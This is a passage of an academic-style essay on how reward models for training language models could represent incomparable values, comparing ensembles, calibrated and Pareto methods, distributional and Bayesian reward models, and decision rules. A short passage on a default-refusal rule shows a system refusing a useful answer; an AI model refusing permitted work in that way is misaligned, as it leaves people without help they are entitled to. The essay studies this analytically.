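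The penalty can reverse a comparison on which all members agree. Both members score A+ above A, but their scores for A+ are slightly further apart, so A+ falls below A if $\lambda$ is above about 4.8. That is a large $\lambda$ for these scores, but the threshold depends on the scale. If the same scores were out of 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be about 0.48, just below the value that Coste and colleagues found best for choosing among drafts.

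Eisenstein and colleagues identified a different weakness in the worst-case rule. Bradley-Terry training determines only the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so each model may add its own constant. If the model with weight 0.6 added 10 to every score, its ranking would stay the same, but the minimum would always come from the other model and B would win with 6.0. They fix this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. In their experiments, the mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum did worse than the other rules.

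Averaging the ensemble members makes sense if their differences are errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But the weights 0.4 and 0.6 are not mistaken estimates of a true weight, so there is no more reason to choose their average, 0.5, than to choose either of them.

### Wang's unanimity ensemble

Wang proposes an ensemble of scalar reward models that differ on purpose, each with its own precise weights on the objectives. The system applies the unanimity rule instead of averaging the members' scores, and treats a conflict between members as the sign of a hard choice. Wang bases this on Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of permissible orderings, in which the orderings resemble the members of a jury. Like the range of weights in the first section, the design passes the small-improvement test. The constants that spoil the worst case don't affect it, because it compares scores only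 within a member.

Wang contrasts this with robust optimisation, which looks for a decision that does well across a range of possible weights. Wang notes that robust optimisation uses a continuous range while the ensemble uses separate weight vectors, but this matters little here, since the two end weights produce the same unanimous ranking as the full range between them. The more important difference is that robust optimisation assumes one of the weights is correct and the designer doesn't know which. In Wang's ensemble, none of them is uniquely correct, so learning more would not shrink the set.

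Wang presents the idea as a conceptual exploration and does not test it. It may take less computation than Wang expects. If a developer already has separate scores for usefulness and caution, adding a member to the ensemble requires only one more weighted sum and no further training. Choosing the weights is harder, and Wang gives no procedure for it. The four-label feedback described earlier is one possible source of weights, because it shows how much conflict between objectives a judge tolerates before answering "incomparable".

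The design also has the same problem with indifference that the shopper's baskets illustrated. Learned networks make it worse because they almost never give two answers identical scores, even when a judge finds them exactly equal. A developer would have to choose a small threshold below which score differences count as ties.

### A working system that abstains

*CUARewardBench* (2025) uses a strict unanimity rule to judge AI agents that operate a computer. The benchmark contains 272 recordings of agents attempting desktop tasks, which human annotators labelled as successes or failures. Its "unanimous prompt ensemble" has three members, made from two vision-language models and two prompt templates, one strict and one more lenient. One model appears twice, once with each template. If all three members give the same verdict, the ensemble returns it, and otherwise it makes no prediction.

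When the ensemble's members unanimously labeled an attempt a success, they were right 89.8% of the time, and when they unanimously labeled one a failure, they were right 93.3% of the time. With a majority vote among the same members, those figures were 81.6% and 84.8%. The published rates imply that the unanimous version abstained on 94 of the 272 recordings. In a second test, on whether individual steps helped or harmed the task, a similar ensemble abstained on 190 of 346 steps.

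These abstentions come from errors rather than conflicts of value. In one recording, an agent had to strike through a line of text and missed the last few characters. A reward model overlooked this and judged the task complete, although a closer look at the screen would have shown that it wasn't. A majority vote would have been right on 63 (67%) of the 94 recordings where the members disagreed. No such accuracy could be calculated for A and B, because there is no correct verdict to compare the vote with.

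The system shows that a reward model can return "no prediction" as a separate output, with a loss of coverage that a developer can measure. The system's developers have not yet used it in reinforcement learning, and they warn that the discarded cases might include some of the most valuable training examples.

### Estimation error and permissible weightings

An ensemble represents incomparability when its members differ because several ways of weighing the values are acceptable, rather than because they have learned imperfectly. More data should remove the disagreement that comes from imperfect learning, but not the disagreement that comes from different acceptable weightings.

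An ensemble of models with different seeds contains only the first kind. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited comparisons and a separate adjustable score for each answer, ranks the answers by how often judges prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule from voting theory. For the coin-flipping judge from the first section, that ranking is A+, B, A. With enough data, every member learns this ranking whatever its seed, so a unanimity rule leaves no pair unranked.

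In an exact tie, by contrast, judges are indifferent between two answers, so the true gap is zero and each member's estimate falls slightly to one side or the other. Five members with independent errors would all fall on the same side only one time in 16, however much data they were trained on. Under the unanimity rule, the other 15 cases would count as hard choices. More data does shrink the estimated gaps, though, so a slight improvement in one answer would soon bring the members into agreement.

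Estimation errors also make a unanimity rule rank fewer pairs as the ensemble grows. If each member gets a clear comparison right 95% of the time, independently of the others, five members will all get it right 77% of the time, and twenty members only 36%. A larger ensemble would therefore produce more "hard choices" even if the underlying values stayed the same.

Reward models can keep disagreeing as data grows because no rater can judge some cases, so persistent disagreement need not reflect permissible weightings. Suppose that in all the labelled pairs, the longer medical answer was also the more accurate one. One reward model might learn to reward length and another accuracy, and both would fit the labels perfectly. They would disagree about a long technical answer with a subtle error that raters can't detect. More labels on ordinary answers would not help if the longer answers were still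 the more accurate ones. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, and it explains why their 25 models agreed on held-out data but disagreed on the outputs of a trained system.

Disagreement on such cases is therefore estimation error that the available data can't remove. Neither disagreement nor agreement is a good guide to whether two responses are comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The assistant's lists were one result of this. An ensemble may also agree on how to rank a pair that no rater has any basis for ranking.

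A developer can partly separate the two sources by varying each on its own. Suppose two models, trained with different seeds, score usefulness and caution, and the developer combines each model's scores with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Both models give an ordinary answer (5, 6). For a technical answer that no rater can check, one model gives (7, 6) and the other gives (3, 6). Changing the model reverses the ranking of these two answers and changing the weight does not, so the disagreement comes from a gap in knowledge. For A and B, if both models give roughly the same scores as before, changing the weight reverses the ranking and changing the model has no effect.

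This check doesn't work for ordinary ensembles, because their members return only an overall score. It also can't rule out that a case is both, since the choice might still be hard even if someone established what the technical answer was worth on each dimension.

### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Some researchers build sets of reward functions to preserve disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, want the share of reward functions that favour an answer to match the share of annotators who do. If reward function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and the weights sum to 1, the ensemble's share for A over B is

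$$\hat{p}(A, B) = \sum_j \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. An ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this share and the annotators' share is at most $\varepsilon$ on average.

Training adds one reward model at a time:

1. Train a first model to predict the fraction of annotators who preferred each answer, without reducing their votes to a majority verdict.
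2. Subtract the ensemble's current share from the annotators' share for every pair.
3. Train a new model to fit these remaining errors.
4. Adjust all the weights to minimise the total error, then return to step 2 or stop.

This procedure is a heuristic, because finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even with one prompt and exact knowledge of the annotators' shares. Small ensembles can still come close. If one picks $k$ annotators at random and uses their reward functions, the expected squared error for any pair is at most $1/(4k)$, so some set of 25 reward functions has an average squared error of 0.01 or less. Halpern and colleagues also bound the difference between the error measured on a finite dataset and the error in the population, apart from a constant that arises from having few annotators per pair.

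They tested the method on four datasets with eight reward models built from Llama-3-8B. The benchmark was the best possible single ranking, which always agrees with the majority. When annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, even that ranking has a squared error of 0.16. Ensembles of two to four models had lower average error than the benchmark on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison is fair for one ranking against several, but it doesn't account for a single Bradley-Terry model's ability to express a split through its predicted probabilities.

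Suppose half the annotators rank the medical answers A+, A, B and the other half rank them B, A+, A. A perfectly calibrated ensemble could consist of those two rankings with equal weight. Under the unanimity rule, A+ ranks above A, and B is not ranked against either. More generally, a perfectly calibrated ensemble is unanimous on exactly the pairs on which all the annotators agree, so it gives the same partial order however it was trained.

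But that partial order describes the group, not anyone in it. Forced choices don't distinguish the two camps from judges who find B incomparable with both A and A+ and choose at random, so the method would return the same ensemble in either case. It would also treat noise as incomparability. For the careless but indifferent judges described earlier, who pick A+ over A only 56% of the time, a calibrated ensemble must contain some members that put A above A+, so the unanimity rule would leave the two unranked even though A+ is plainly better.

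Unanimity is also hard to establish from so few votes. One of the datasets, MultiPref, has about four annotators per pair. If 80% of people prefer one answer, four random annotators will all prefer it 41% of the time. An approximately calibrated ensemble can also be unanimous where people disagree. Ignoring a 5% minority on some pair adds only 0.0025 to the squared error there, but it makes an unranked pair ranked.

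Different sets of rankings can also produce the same shares. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among A, B and M. Half of the ensemble might rank them A, B, M and half M, B, A. Or half might rank them B, A, M and half M, A, B. Both ensembles are perfectly calibrated. Maximality permits all three answers in either case, but E-admissibility excludes B in the first and A in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, how often people would rank a given answer first can't be determined from pairwise data.

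Recording who gave each answer would help identify the mix of preferences in a population. The social-choice survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that two comparisons per annotator can identify this mix under mild structural conditions, whereas one cannot.

Finally, an admissible utility has to be an acceptable way to weigh the values, and calibration doesn't test for that. Halpern and colleagues come closest with a theorem about outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with random annotators far more often than the best single ranking does. For any $\beta \ge 2$, members whose disagreement exceeds roughly $\beta$ times the minimum can hold at most $1/(\beta - 1)$ of the total weight, and removing them reduces calibration by only a limited amount. This limit is loose for contested questions. In MultiPref the average majority is 63%, so even the best ranking disagrees with a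 random annotator at least 37% of the time. Disagreement can't exceed 100%, so $\beta$ can't usefully exceed 2.7, and at that value outliers could still hold 59% of the weight. The outlier test also measures popularity, and an unpopular weighting may still be reasonable.

### Pareto-optimal preference learning

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, treat every comparison in the data as a separate objective. A reward function passes a comparison if it ranks that pair as the annotator did, and it is Pareto-optimal if no other function passes all the same comparisons and at least one more. Their method, POPL, searches for many such functions with *lexicase selection*, a technique from evolutionary computing:

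1. Start with a pool of random reward functions.
2. Shuffle the comparisons and go through them in order. At each one, discard the functions that fail it, unless all the remaining ones fail.
3. When one function is left or the comparisons run out, copy a survivor into the next pool. Repeat with new shuffles until that pool is full.
4. Add a little random noise to every function and start again from step 2, until performance stops improving.

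The comparison that comes first in a shuffle takes priority over later ones that contradict it, so different shuffles favour different viewpoints. Nobody has to specify how many groups of annotators there are or who belongs to each.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues state a theorem that, without noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal for the pooled comparisons. The argument is simplest for reward functions when every group labels every pair. A function that matches one group's ranking agrees with all of that group's comparisons. Any other function that agrees with them all must rank every pair the same way, so it can't agree with any more of the pooled comparisons. This argument fails if each group labels only some pairs, because a function could agree with one group on the pairs that group labelled, agree with another group on other pairs, and so dominate the first group's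 true ranking.

The converse is false even with complete labels, which matters for anyone who wants to read the pool by unanimity. If each of the two camps labels all three pairs once, the ranking A, B, A+ passes "A over B" from one camp and "B over A+" from the other. No ranking can pass both of these and also put A+ above A, so this ranking is Pareto-optimal. Yet nobody holds this ranking, and it reverses the only comparison on which both camps agree. If the pool contained all six possible rankings, lexicase selection would pick this one about one time in twelve, whereas a perfectly calibrated ensemble could not include it. A designer could prevent this by restricting the pool to weighted sums with positive weights on usefulness and caution, all of which rank A+ above A.

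Labelling mistakes are another risk. If an annotator accidentally marks A as better than A+ and that comparison comes first in a shuffle, it eliminates every function that ranks the pair correctly.

In one simulation with two hidden groups of simulated annotators, an agent had to reach a goal through either of two doors, and each group preferred a different door. POPL found a policy for each group, while repeated training with a standard method found a policy for only one. On simulated robot arms, where one hidden group wanted speed and the other wanted safe movement, POPL found policies that suited each group and strong compromises between them.

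The language-model experiment mixed comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness and removed the labels that distinguished them. POPL varied only the last layer of a trained reward model, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The table shows how often jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, succeeded against each reward model, and how accurately each model judged helpfulness.

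| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| POPL, mean of the pool | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, 10th percentile of the pool | 15.0% | 65.7% |

This experiment comes closer to incomparability than the simulated groups do. One person can value both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the different reward functions could represent different ways of weighing them. However, lexicase selection tends to favour the corners of the Pareto front. A pool that reached both corners would include functions that put almost all their weight on one value or the other. Unanimity across that pool would be close to Pareto dominance and would likewise tend to leave easy choices unranked.

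Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues score each answer by its mean or its 10th percentile across the pool, rather than requiring unanimity, so the ranking is complete again. The 10th percentile is a softer version of the worst case, and it gives the same result when the pool splits into two equal groups. If half the reward functions in the pool had a weight of 0.4 and half had 0.6, A+ would score 5.2 and B 5.0.

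## Distributional and uncertainty-aware reward models

Like an ensemble, a single reward model can give each answer a spread of scores, by outputting a probability distribution or an interval instead of one number. In some designs the spread describes variation in people's judgements, which remains however much data the model trains on. In others it describes the model's own uncertainty, which shrinks as it trains on more data. As with ensembles, a spread that shrinks to nothing can't represent incomparability.

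### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the distributional approach to deal with *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects a judge's answer but isn't available to the reward model. Examples include the judge's identity, the objective the judge applied, and a lapse of attention. In their hypothetical example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid scheme for low-income students. Training therefore suppresses this information, which seriously harms the few users who need it.

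Let $u(a, z)$ be the utility of option $a$ in hidden context $z$. Comparison data reveal only $p(a,b)$, the share of contexts in which $a$ beats $b$, with ties counted as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks the $n$ options by their *Borda count*,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b),$$

which is the average chance of beating an option drawn at random. This is the theorem behind the earlier point that ensemble members with different seeds all learn the same ranking, and its proof is short. At the best fit to unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the slope of the loss is zero for every score $r(a)$, which means that predicted wins equal actual wins:

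$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b) = n\,\mathrm{BC}(a).$$

(Comparing an option with itself adds one half to both sides.) The left side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count always has a higher score.

This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. If 80% of students lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, the information is worth 1.2 points on average but loses 80% of its comparisons. The rankings can differ even when majorities agree with the averages. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, three options have average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. The best option beats each of the others 60% of the time, but the middle one beats the worst 90% of the time, so the middle one has the highest Borda count.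 The rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option.

No other training method can always recover the averages from comparisons alone. Suppose $a$ is always worth 0 and $b$ is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability. People choose $b$ half the time. They would also choose it half the time if it were worth 1 or −3 with equal probability, but its average would then be −1 instead of 1.

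A judge with conflicting values fits this framework if $z$ is the weight she happens to apply. With weights spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the Borda counts of A+, B and A are 0.71, 0.46 and 0.33, the same order as for the coin-flipping judge.

### Learning a distribution for each response

Distributional preference learning (DPL) replaces the single score with a distribution that should show how an option's utility varies with hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. When a judge prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

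$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the categorical version, the network assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores $u_1, \dots, u_m$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(u_i \mid a)\,p(u_j \mid b)\,c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i > u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Both losses use the probability that a score drawn from $a$'s distribution exceeds one drawn independently from $b$'s.

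Siththaranjan and colleagues emphasise that the spread of these distributions doesn't reflect a shortage of data and can persist even with unlimited comparisons. That makes DPL a better candidate for representing incomparability than an ensemble of models trained with different seeds. They also define $r^2$ as the variance of the mean scores across responses divided by the total variance. A low $r^2$ suggests that hidden context has a large effect.

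They tested DPL on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. Mixing the two parts did not hide which objective applied to each comparison, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide it, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the original objective, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time.

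The reward models, built from LLaMA-2-7B, then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher.

| Reward model, trained on the mixed data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | 30.5% | 68.4% |
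| Mean-and-variance DPL, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises a wide spread. Without this rule, both distributional versions preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal, but judges applying the two objectives would disagree about it, and its wider distribution gave it a lower 1st percentile. These results concern only the reward models' scores, since the experimenters didn't train a chatbot with the models.

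The mixture also showed up as a lower $r^2$. In the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 with helpfulness data alone, 0.77 with harmlessness data alone and 0.53 with both. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since 0.53 corresponds to mixed objectives in one version and a single objective in the other, $r^2$ is useful only for comparing datasets under the same version. A wide distribution also doesn't show what caused it, because DPL learns from forced choices.

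### Quantiles and Bayesian posteriors

More recent work mostly tries to measure how far a developer can trust the reward model. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a model on numerical ratings to predict several quantiles of the rating a response will receive. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the *pinball loss* is

$$\rho_\tau(e) = \tau\max(0, e) + (1-\tau)\max(0, -e),$$

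where $e$ is the actual rating minus the prediction. At $\tau = 0.9$, predicting a point too low costs 0.9 and predicting a point too high costs 0.1, so the best prediction is one that 90% of ratings fall below. Pan and colleagues then use held-out ratings to adjust the width of the intervals until they contain about 90% of them.

The median becomes the reward, and the width of the interval determines how much the language model learns from it. In GRPO, each response's advantage is multiplied by

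$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where the noise term grows with the response's interval, and the signal term estimates how much true quality varies within the group. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a brief tip. A standard reward model gives 8 points to a good answer and 20 to a long, repetitive one, so GRPO assigns them advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. A wide interval would shrink the second figure almost to zero. Their experiments cover only the accuracy of the reward model. On the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals, the predictions explained 98.5% of the variance in severity ratings on a safety dataset, compared with 95.5% for the best alternative.

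The multiplier can shrink an advantage but never reverse its sign, and every response still gets one number. If a response has a wide interval because it does well on one value and badly on another, the method treats the conflict as measurement error and learns less from that response.

Bayesian methods start from uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate this uncertainty, including ensembles and a Bayesian linear head. The linear head computes the reward as $\theta \cdot z$, where $z$ is a list of features that a fixed language model extracts from the response. The Laplace approximation treats $\theta$ as normally distributed around its best-fitting value $\hat\theta$, with a covariance matrix $H^{-1}$ that depends on how sharply the loss curves at that value. A response has a mean reward of $\hat\theta \cdot z$ and a standard deviation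 of $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, which falls as comparisons accumulate.

*RewardUQ* compares methods for uncertainty-aware reward modelling. No method was consistently best, and starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards often mattered more than the choice of method. The paper counts a prediction as confident when the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap, and its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. Because every test pair has a labelled winner, the score can't credit a model for identifying a pair as incomparable.

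*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses the Laplace approximation to decide which comparisons to request. One of its two selection modes pairs the current best response with the rival whose chance of winning is most uncertain, and the other favours strong rivals. On a two-variable test problem, an equal mix of the modes needed the fewest comparisons.

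A Bayesian posterior can become too certain if the model assumes a single utility function plus random error. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, which samples whole reward functions from such a posterior, on simulated comparisons from two equally common groups. Most of the samples reflected one group's preferences, and none suited the other group well. The model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) separates ambiguity in people's preferences from its own uncertainty. It represents the first with random features for each response and the second with random weights in the last layer.

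### What separate distributions lose

Over weights from 0.4 to 0.6, A scores between 5.0 and 6.0, and A+ between 5.2 and 6.3. The intervals overlap, so the two are incomparable under an interval rule, although A+ scores 0.2 to 0.3 points higher at every weight. The overlap comes from comparing A's score at a weight of 0.6 with A+'s score at 0.4, but any single utility function applies the same weight to both.

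*RewardUQ* also bounds the probability that one response beats another, using the top of one interval and the bottom of the other. For these intervals, the probability that A+ beats A is bounded between 31% and 79%. If both responses have the same weight, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability between 55% and 57%.

B's score also lies between 5.0 and 6.0, but it falls as the weight on usefulness rises. If every weight in the range is equally likely, A and B have exactly the same distribution. A rule that uses only separate distributions lacks the information to distinguish them, so it must treat A+ against A the same as A+ against B, and it fails the small-improvement test. With independent draws, for example, A+ beats either one 71% of the time. The true figures are 100% against A and 62% against B.

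A trained model doesn't have to reproduce the true ranges. Mean-and-variance DPL can fit the choices among these three answers almost perfectly by giving A and A+ narrow distributions and B a wide one. An interval rule would then pass the test. But, as with the fixed margins in the first section, no intervals pass it once B also has an improved version, B+. Suppose A+'s interval is entirely above A's, and B+'s is entirely above B's. If the top of A's interval is at least as high as the top of B's, then A+ is entirely above B as well. Otherwise, B+ is entirely above A. Either way, the rule ranks a pair that should be unranked.

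Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe a similar loss of information for sequences of states. Suppose states X and Y are each worth 1 to one group of people and 0 to another, while Z is worth the reverse. Visiting X and Y benefits only one group, whereas visiting Y and Z benefits both. But each state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, so separate distributions can't distinguish the two routes. They think this isn't a problem for single responses, because a response's risk depends only on its own distribution. This is true of risk, but whether A+ dominates A depends on how their scores vary together.

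### Keeping the scores together

A joint distribution records how the scores of different answers vary together. The Bayesian linear head already has one, because each possible $\theta$ scores every response. For responses with features $z$ and $z'$, the standard deviation of the difference in reward is

$$\sqrt{(z - z')^\top H^{-1} (z - z')}.$$

Reporting a separate interval for each response discards this. In the medical example, $z$ would contain the usefulness and caution scores, and $\theta$ their weights. With evenly spread weights, the standard deviation is 0.29 for A's score and 0.32 for A+'s. The difference between these two scores averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The difference between A+ and B also averages 0.25, but its standard deviation is 0.61. The joint distribution therefore distinguishes a small, certain improvement from a conflict in which either response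 could be better.

A distribution over whole reward functions, like the calibrated ensembles of Halpern and colleagues, keeps the same information, because every function scores A+ and A with the same weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead attaches the uncertainty to each pair, using a Beta distribution over the probability that one response beats the other. In principle, this distribution could concentrate near 100% for A+ against A and near 62% for A+ against B, with its width showing how much evidence supports each figure. However, separate judgments on pairs may not form a transitive ranking.

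Learning a joint distribution over scores may require asking judges to compare more than two options at a time. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that the scores of all options come from one multivariate normal distribution. They prove that pairwise choices can't determine its correlations, however many choices a developer collects. For instance, if all the means are equal, each option in a pair is chosen half the time whatever the correlations. Asking judges to pick the best of three determines the distribution, apart from changes of scale and shifts shared by all the scores, which never affect a choice.

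To see why, suppose the options are A, a reworded copy of A, and B, all with the same mean score. If the scores of A and its copy almost always move together, judges choosing among all three pick B about half the time and each version of A about a quarter of the time. If the scores are independent, judges pick each option a third of the time. In both cases, judges comparing only two of the options pick each one half the time.

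Pairwise choices are still enough to show that A+ beats A almost every time, so developers can find clear improvements without knowing the correlations. They need the correlations only for larger sets of options, for example when applying E-admissibility.

### How the usual scores rank every pair

Even a perfect joint distribution yields a complete ranking if the system reduces it to one score per answer. With evenly spread weights, the mean is 5.75 for A+ and 5.5 for B, the 10th percentile is 5.31 for A+ and 5.10 for B, and the mean minus one standard deviation is 5.43 for A+ and 5.21 for B. All three scores put A+ above B and tie A with B, as the ensemble rules did. M scores 5.4 at every weight, so it ranks first by the 10th percentile but not by the other two.

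Comparing answers by their probability of winning also ranks A+ above B if the threshold is 62% or lower. A 95% threshold would leave that pair unranked and still rank A+ above A, provided that the system used the joint distribution. But the resulting ranking may not be transitive. If X beats Y and Y beats Z with probability 95% each, the probability that X beats Z could be as low as 90%. A 100% threshold restores the unanimity rule, but under a normal distribution a win is never certain unless the difference in reward has zero variance.

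### Incomparability as uncertainty about one ranking

Taking the mean would be reasonable if incomparability were only uncertainty about a single true ranking. If we apply the ignorance explanation from the first section to weights, usefulness has one correct weight, and people who call A and B incomparable don't know what it is. If A could be as much as a point better or worse than B, one more useful detail isn't enough to show that A+ is better than B.

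The distribution over weights would then represent beliefs, and standard decision theory would recommend the answer with the highest expected score. Choosing A+ over B would be a sensible bet, and it would not hide any incomparability because none would exist. Trying to learn the true weight would also be worthwhile. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, knowing the correct one before choosing between A+ and B would raise the expected score from 5.75 to about 5.90. The developer would still need a joint distribution, because not knowing the weight is no reason to doubt that A+ is better than A.

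The main question is whether anything could reveal the correct weight. More forced choices from a conflicted judge would only establish more precisely that she picks A+ over B 62% of the time. A defender of the uncertainty view could average the weights behind her choices, treating them as noisy measurements of the true weight, but this assumes that a true weight exists, which is the point in dispute. Someone who rejects that assumption could still start with beliefs about the weight, but those beliefs would then decide the outcome. A+ has a higher expected score than B only if the average weight is above 0.476, so beliefs centred on 0.5 favour A+ and beliefs centred on 0.47 favour B.

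Both explanations may be right about different pairs. Drago and colleagues, who model only conflicts between objectives, note that practical reward-learning methods don't distinguish these conflicts from missing or ambiguous information. A model could do so by representing uncertainty about the range of admissible weights rather than about a single weight. Suppose a judge's range ends at 0.6, but the data don't yet establish whether it starts at 0.4 or 0.48. If it starts at 0.4, A+ and B are incomparable, but if it starts at 0.48, A+ is better. More evidence could settle where the range starts without shrinking it to a single weight.

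## Choosing one output when the options are incomparable

A deployed system usually has to give one answer, even if it has left A and B unranked. *The Specification Trap* bases its objection to Pareto methods on this. It grants that a Pareto front can keep conflicting values apart without converting them into a common unit, but argues that this only postpones the conversion until the system acts. The system can then select from the front in three ways:

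- An unstated weighting brings back the exchange rate that the front avoided.
- An arbitrary pick gives up the claim that the choice is aligned with human values.
- Asking a person every time doesn't scale. The answers also show only what someone chose, which doesn't settle what the system ought to choose.

The objection to arbitrary picking is too strong. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) uses the philosopher Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent makes. If A and B are incomparable, the preferences permit both and require neither. A system that picks A would violate a ranking it was given only if A+, which ranks above A, was also available. When A and B are the only options, either choice also meets Sen's standard, because neither is worse than the other.

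Something other than the stated values still decides between incomparable outputs, and over millions of requests the effect can be large. A medical assistant that always chose the more useful answer in such cases would give the public much blunter advice than one that always chose the more cautious answer, even if no single answer was a mistake.

### What each rule does after a small improvement

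The table shows what several rules do with A = (8, 3) and B = (3, 8), and then with A+ = (8.5, 3) in place of A. The admissible weights on usefulness again run from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Rule | A or B | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | tie | A+ |
| Fixed weight of 0.45 | B | B |
| Coin flip between undominated answers | A or B | A+ or B |
| Keep the default, B, unless something beats it | B | B |
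| Show all undominated answers | A and B | A+ and B |
| Ask a person | asks | asks again |

**Fixed weights.** With a weight of 0.45, the small improvement doesn't change the choice, but only because B was well ahead. The choice switches once A's usefulness passes about 9.1, and near that point a tiny improvement is enough to change it. Self-driving cars also use this method. Wang describes planners that combine safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use into one cost function, with weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. Nobody claims these weights are a considered judgement about how to distribute risk.

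The result is different when the second criterion is unrelated to the values. Benavoli and colleagues cite evidence that people often choose in two stages, first narrowing the options to the undominated ones and then applying another test. Suppose a system picks the shortest undominated answer. A has 100 words, B has 110 and A+ has 120; A+ dominates A, and B is incomparable to both. Offered two answers at a time, the system picks A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. No ranking fits these choices, so the system has no hidden weighting. However, when the choice is between A and B, improving A to A+ makes the system switch to B, which a developer is unlikely to want.

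A coin flip gives the improved answer the same chance as the original had, as the small-improvement test requires. But the odds depend on how many similar answers are available. If A′ = (8.1, 2.9) joins A and B, none of the three beats another at every admissible weight, so an even draw gives a useful but blunt answer two-thirds of the time. If A+ then replaces A, it also eliminates A′, and the chance of a useful answer falls to a half. A developer could avoid this by grouping similar answers before drawing.

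Philosophers disagree about when a coin flip is appropriate. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, allows it when the options are incomparable, when the chooser is uncertain, or when a concept is vague. She holds that parity itself never justifies a coin flip, although an outside reason such as saving time might. Wang sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but agrees that it would be unfitting for Sartre's student. The importance of the choice seems to explain this difference better than the distinction between parity and incomparability, since holidays can be on a par too.

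Keeping the default also passes the test, but it gives whoever sets the default a lot of influence. Suppose the default is a refusal that scores (0, 9). B beats it at every admissible weight, but A+ loses to it at a weight of 0.4, where A+ scores 5.2 and the refusal scores 5.4. If A+ is the only answer available, the system refuses until the answer's usefulness rises above 9.

**Showing several options.** A list of undominated answers, like a portfolio of language-model policies, preserves the incomparability only until someone chooses one. In the liver-allocation study, each policy was a complete rule for ranking patients, and one ranked them by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. Policymakers could find two rules incomparable, but once they adopted one, it ranked every patient for every liver.

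### Swapping down in two steps

A rule that is reasonable for a single choice can lead to a worse outcome when applied repeatedly. Suppose an assistant revises a medical leaflet that currently contains A+. On Monday it replaces A+ with B, which is permissible because the two are incomparable. On Tuesday it replaces B with A, which is permissible for the same reason. The leaflet now contains A, which is worse than A+, although neither replacement went against a preference.

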